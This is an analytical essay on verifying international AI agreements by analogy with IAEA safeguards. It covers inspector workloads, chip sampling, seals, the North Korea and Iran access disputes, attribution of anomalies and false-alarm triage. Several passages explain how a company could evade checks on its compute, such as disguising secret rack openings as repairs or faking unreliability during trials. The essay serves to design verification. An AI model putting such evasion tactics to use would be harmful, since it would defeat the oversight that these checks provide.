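The IAEA is a useful comparison for estimating the size of an AI inspectorate. It makes about 3,000 field verifications a year, which in 2024 covered over 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations, by its own count. According to Nuclear Engineering International, IAEA inspectors spent over 14,000 days in the field in 2023. That is about 11 days per location. The agency had 280 inspectors in 2021, so if the number was similar in 2023, each spent about 50 days in the field that year on average.

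Evaluating an AI company can take far longer. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's study of one question at one company, research speed, used the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks, or roughly 140 working days of staff time, and included about fifteen interviews.

Examining chips takes less expertise, but there are far more of them. To decide how many items to check, the IAEA uses the formula

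*n* = *N*(1 − *β*^(1/*D*)),

where *N* is the number of items, *D* is the number of defective ones that inspectors want to be able to catch, and *β* is the chance of missing them all. For a data centre with 10,000 chips, 100 of them altered, inspectors who want a 90 per cent chance of picking at least one altered chip have to examine 228.

If the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips were all in data centres of 10,000 chips, there would be 2,020 sites. Examining 228 chips at each site once a year would take about 460 inspectors, using Shavit's assumption that each inspector can examine 1,000 chips a year. Four visits a year with a fresh sample each time would take over 1,800. These figures are only a rough guide because real sites vary greatly in size.

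Hiring inspectors could be difficult. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. An inspectorate would need some such engineers to judge whether a re-run job matched its record, though not to read serial numbers. The chemical weapons inspectorate also lets staff stay for at most seven years, which the researchers blame for a loss of expertise.

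Good seals would reduce the work considerably. At 72 chips to a rack, the 10,000 chips would fill 139 racks. If reading a seal took ten minutes, two inspectors could check every rack in about 12 hours. They could limit the slower examination of chips to racks with a damaged seal or a record of repairs.

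## Acting on broken seals, mismatches and refused access

If inspectors find a damaged seal on one of the company's racks, they can't tell from the damage what happened. A technician may have caught the seal with a cable, it may have failed by itself, or somebody may have opened the rack to change what was inside. If the seal is on a drum of uranium, inspectors can measure the contents again and ask the state to explain any shortfall.

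### What inspectors can measure again

In a data centre, inspectors can recount the 72 chips in the rack, look for alterations and have the installed weights hashed again. These checks show the rack's state on the day of the visit, so inspectors can't be sure what it computed before then unless somebody kept a record.

How much computing is in doubt depends partly on whether the seal records when it was opened. At 40 per cent of their peak speed, 72 chips like those in the earlier example do about 2.5 × 10^21 operations a day. A passive seal doesn't show when it broke, so if the last visit was 90 days ago, 2.2 × 10^23 operations are in doubt. If an active seal had logged a single opening ten days ago, only the operations since then would be in doubt, or 2.5 × 10^22.

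| Anomaly | What inspectors can still check | What they need from the time |
|---|---|---|
| **Broken seal on a rack** | The number, identity and condition of the chips | Records of what the rack computed |
| **Weights with the wrong hash** | The file installed today | Earlier hashes, and the date of the change |
| **A re-run answer that differs** | The answer, as often as they like | The question, the recorded answer, the random seed and the software version |
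| **Unexplained power use** | Whether the meter works | Job records and meter readings for that day |

Good records, unlike uranium, let inspectors return to the same event years later with better tools. Cankaya points out that a cheat would have to guess which tricks future software might miss. But this works only while the company keeps the readable data, because inspectors can use a hash to check a record but not to recover it.

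Examining the hardware after every opening would be too expensive. At the failure rate of the Llama 3 training run, 10,000 chips would need about 1,500 repairs a year. If each repair opened a rack of 72 chips, inspectors would have to examine about 110,000 chips a year. Under Shavit's assumption of 1,000 chips per inspector, one building would need 110 inspectors. A verifier would therefore have to accept a repair record or camera footage to explain most openings, so a company that wanted to open a rack secretly would try to disguise the opening as a repair.

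### North Korea removes the seals

Inspectors can't repeat their measurements if the state keeps them out, as North Korea has done twice. In December 2002 it cut the IAEA's seals at its Yongbyon nuclear complex, disabled the cameras and ordered the inspectors to leave. Some of the seals had covered about 8,000 spent fuel rods containing plutonium. In January 2003 North Korea announced it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The IAEA's board reported the country to the UN Security Council the next month, but the council did not impose sanctions until 2006, the year of North Korea's first nuclear test.

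Under a new deal, inspectors returned in 2007 to monitor the shutdown of Yongbyon. In April 2009 North Korea ended its cooperation again, had the inspectors remove their seals and switch off their cameras, and sent them home. It tested a second nuclear device the following month. In its annual report for 2022, the IAEA said it had not implemented safeguards in North Korea and so could not draw any conclusion about the country.

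North Korea was open about breaking the seals. The agency knew immediately that it had lost track of the fuel rods, and other governments had almost four years to act before the first nuclear test. They would have much less time with AI. A company that ordered inspectors out of its data centre would already have working chips, and could finish a 60-day training run before diplomats agreed on a response.

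### Iran narrows access, then closes its sites

Iran reduced access in stages. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), a report to the agency's board dated 4 June, Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021. It also stopped giving early notice of new nuclear plants and stopped letting inspectors into the workshops that make centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Inspectors could still visit the declared enrichment plants, so they kept track of the uranium, but the agency can no longer say how many centrifuges Iran has. An AI verifier would be in a similar position if it could inspect a company's declared data centres but not the factories that made its chips.

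On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement because Iran had failed for years to cooperate over undeclared material and activities at several places. The board also found that the agency could not verify that Iran had not diverted nuclear material. This second finding allows the board to act on a lack of evidence without accusing Iran of diversion. A finding of this kind would be useful in an AI agreement, because inspectors might find nothing more than a missing log.

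Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan the same day, and inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites that morning, and the United States joined in on 22 June. The agency stopped all verification when the attacks began, and by the end of the month it had decided to withdraw its inspectors.

At that point, by the agency's estimate, Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60 per cent. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of it. A significant quantity of highly enriched uranium contains 25 kg of uranium-235, so the stock came to at most

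440.9 kg × 0.60 ÷ 25 kg ≈ 10.6 significant quantities.

The 8 kg that inspectors had not verified held less than a fifth of the material needed for one bomb, so the accounts for this material were in good order on the day the agency lost track of it. ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026) cites a similar estimate from the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, who thought the stock could be enough for up to ten bombs but stressed that this did not mean Iran had one.

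Under its guidelines, the agency should verify highly enriched uranium every month, according to Reuters' *Verifying Iran's enriched uranium stock long overdue, IAEA report says* (2025). By early December 2026, it had not verified Iran's stock for nearly 18 months. In its June report, the agency could not provide any information on the stock's current size, composition or whereabouts.

Inspectors have used satellite pictures to identify what to ask about, but have found few answers in them. In February 2026 the agency told Iran that it had seen regular vehicle traffic around the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium. The agency could not tell from the pictures what the vehicles were carrying. It asked to inspect the tunnels, and Iran replied that they had been illegally attacked.

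If Iran let inspectors into the tunnels tomorrow, they could weigh whatever uranium was there. The bombing could have destroyed or buried some of the material, so they might not be able to explain a shortfall, but they would have a new figure to work from. A gap of the same length at the company's data centre would be harder to fill. Running at 40 per cent of their peak, its 10,000 chips could do about 1.9 × 10^26 operations in 18 months, and without records nobody could reconstruct any of them.

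### Attempts to restore access

The complete stop to inspections that began in June 2025 lasted about two and a half months. Inspectors were back at the Bushehr nuclear power plant by the end of August (IAEA, 2026). In September, Grossi and Iran's foreign minister signed an agreement in Cairo on how to resume inspections. By 19 November, inspectors had visited many of the sites the attacks had missed, Grossi told the board (IAEA, 2025). Iran cancelled the Cairo agreement the next day, when the board passed another resolution against the country. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026, and the agency stopped work a second time.

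Inspectors returned to Bushehr in early June. Later that month the two sides in the war signed a memorandum on ending it, and Grossi said inspections would go ahead (Reuters, *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections*, 2026). But the bombed sites stayed closed. Grossi asked for immediate access at a Security Council meeting in October (Al-Monitor, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access*, 2026). In November the agency still did not know exactly where the new Isfahan plant was or whether it contained nuclear material (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026). The only inspections in the previous quarter had been at Bushehr (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026).

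Three of Iran's 22 declared facilities are at Bushehr, but none of the country's four enrichment plants is. A count of inspections would show that Iran admitted inspectors in 2026, but not that it kept them away from the material that worried them most. A company could similarly open its least-used data centre to inspectors and refuse visits to its busiest.

Iran says it cannot safely admit inspectors to places that other countries have bombed and might bomb again. PressTV's *Iran’s nuclear chief* (2026), from an Iranian state broadcaster, reports that Iran also requires the IAEA to condemn the attacks first. In a joint statement, published as UK Government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), the United States, Britain, France and Germany replied that the Bushehr visits show Iran can arrange inspections when it wants to. They also cited the IAEA's view that no technical or safety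 reason prevents inspectors from returning.

Danger could explain why Iran won't let people into a damaged tunnel. It doesn't explain as well why Iran hasn't sent the agency a written report on the uranium, which its safeguards agreement requires without delay. However, Iran may fear that reporting where the uranium is would help its enemies bomb it. Governments negotiating over AI might have a similar worry, since a full declaration of their data centres would also show enemies where to attack.

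### From a finding to a response

Safeguards partly worked in both countries. Other governments knew that North Korea had broken the seals, and they know roughly how much Iranian uranium is unaccounted for. But the seals and accounting records could not restore the inspectors' access or make anyone respond.

The board waited almost 15 months after finding Iran in breach to report it to the Security Council. The four governments called this delay "patience and prudence" in another joint statement, UK Government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), and said it had given Iran further chances to comply. On 9 September 2026, 23 of the board's 35 members voted for the referral. China, Russia and Niger voted against it, eight abstained and one did not vote.

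The referral is unlikely to lead to new penalties because China and Russia can veto them. The two countries joined Iran in stating that the referral had no legal basis and risked politicising a technical matter, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). After an earlier referral in 2006, by contrast, the council ordered Iran to halt some of its nuclear work and imposed a series of sanctions when it did not. A nuclear deal suspended those measures in 2015, and they came back into force in 2025.

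The United States and China can each veto Security Council resolutions, so the Council could not punish either of them for breaking an AI agreement. Each would have to respond to the other's violations itself, such as by restricting trade or leaving the agreement. A threat to leave is credible only if the government making it could quickly restart the work it had given up.

An AI agreement would also need to settle the early stages of a dispute in days. In the 15 months between the board's finding and its referral, a company could complete seven 60-day training runs one after another.

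North Korea and Iran are also unrepresentative cases, because both governments refused access openly. If somebody had opened a seal and closed it again without a trace, as the Los Alamos team did in its laboratory, the IAEA would have recorded the seal as intact. The known breaches therefore show what happens after a government openly defies inspectors, but provide almost no evidence of how often somebody has fooled them.

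### Fault, update or cheating

Anomalies at an AI site would usually be less clear than a severed seal. Suppose the verifier regenerates one of the company's logged answers and gets a different result. A chip may have made an error, the company may have updated its software, or a different model may have written the answer. The cause can be innocent, such as the outdated conversation template that Karvonen and colleagues found in two or more public services.

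A failed hash check looks the same whether the cause was cheating, a cosmic ray that flipped one bit, or a mistake in the checking software. Cankaya calls this the attribution problem. If the company can always blame a malfunction, it has less to fear from detection. But if the verifier treats every bug as a violation, false accusations will soon destroy the agreement.

Iraq provides examples of both a missed violation and a false accusation. Inspectors missed its secret nuclear programme before 1991, and in 2003 the United States and its allies invaded over weapons that turned out not to exist. Cankaya cites the invasion as a warning against escalating a dispute on ambiguous technical evidence.

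Plausible excuses can weaken deterrence a great deal. Cankaya takes from cryptography the rule that cheating is not worthwhile if the chance of detection multiplied by the cost of getting caught is greater than the expected gain. To allow for excuses, let *p* be the chance that a check flags the cheating, *a* the chance that investigators then attribute it to cheating, *C* the cost of getting caught and *G* the gain. A rational cheat holds back if

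*p* × *a* × *C* > *G*.

Suppose the check flags 90 per cent of violations and the penalty is five times the gain from cheating. If investigators always identify the cause, the expected penalty is 4.5 times the gain, enough to deter cheating. If they identify it in only one case in five, the expected penalty falls to 0.9 times the gain, which is too low to deter. The result is the same if investigators are always right but governments impose the penalty only one time in five. Better sensors would not help much in either case, since even perfect detection would only make the expected penalty equal to the gain.

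The pass-or-fail tests that Baker and colleagues propose for secret files make attribution harder, because a "fail" doesn't show the cause. To find out more, the verifier has to ask for information that the test was designed to hide. A single failed test should therefore lead to another test, and a public accusation should require much stronger evidence.

### A day of false alarms

Cankaya expects an automated system to screen millions of workloads a day, even if it checks only a small random sample. At one million checks a day and a false-alarm rate of one in 10,000, the verifier would get 100 false alarms a day, or 36,500 a year. If each took an inspector half a day to resolve, and inspectors worked 220 days a year, the verifier would need about 83 full-time inspectors to resolve them all.

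A sensible verifier would start with checks that take less effort. Suppose that re-running the work on separate hardware clears 95 per cent of the false alarms, and that the company's repair and update records explain four-fifths of the rest. Suppose also that the second run mistakenly clears 5 per cent of genuine violations, and that the records appear to explain 30 per cent of those that remain. If the first check flags one genuine violation that day, the averages are as follows.

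| Stage | False alarms left | Genuine violations left | Share of alarms that are genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| First automatic check | 100 | 1 | 1% |
| After a second run | 5 | 0.95 | 16% |
| After checking the records | 1 | 0.67 | 40% |

Inspectors now have fewer than two cases a day to investigate, and each deserves to be taken seriously. But the verifier has also dismissed a third of the genuine violations. The percentages are illustrative, because nobody has operated such a system or measured its errors.

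The example also assumes that false alarms occur independently. But a software update could make thousands of checks fail in one afternoon, and a second run with the old software would fail too. If the company had registered the update beforehand, inspectors would have expected the mismatches. If the company mentions the update only after the alarms, it could be the true cause or an excuse.

### Agreeing on the steps beforehand

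Cankaya wants both sides to test the system before it is used, so that they learn what typical false alarms look like and what causes them. They should also agree on how many faults to tolerate, because somebody could trigger faults on purpose.

For example, suppose an honest company's equipment produces an average of four unexplained faults a week during the trial, and the two sides agree to investigate any week with more than ten. If the faults occur independently, an honest company would exceed that limit about once in seven years. A company that added three deliberate faults a week would exceed it about once in ten weeks. The difference would be clearer over a year, with about 364 faults instead of 208. This works only if the company runs the trial honestly, because a company that expected to need excuses could make its equipment look unreliable during the trial, and the verifier would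 then accept a higher limit.

Cankaya proposes that when an alarm remains unexplained, the company reveal more at each stage until investigators can attribute the anomaly to a technical error or deliberate cheating. For the mismatched answer, the company might first hand over that day's software records, then the logs of neighbouring requests, and finally the machine itself. Cankaya's draft leaves open what such an investigation should involve, which he regards as partly a political question.

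An honest company would lose some privacy at each stage. A verifier seeking the company's secrets would therefore have a reason to raise doubtful alarms, just as a cheating company has a reason to blame faults. The rules would have to limit both, for instance by having the third party's computers repeat the test before the company had to disclose anything more.

The two sides would also have to decide whether the machines keep running during an investigation. At 40 per cent of their peak, the company's 10,000 chips do about 3.5 × 10^23 operations a day, so a forbidden training run could pass a limit of 10^25 operations in 29 days. Stopping the chips would remove that risk but cost the company $480,000 a day if each chip rents for $2 an hour. At one false alarm a day, no company would agree to stop the whole site each time. A company might accept stopping one rack, at about $3,500 a day, but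 this would do little to interrupt a training run spread across the other 138 racks.
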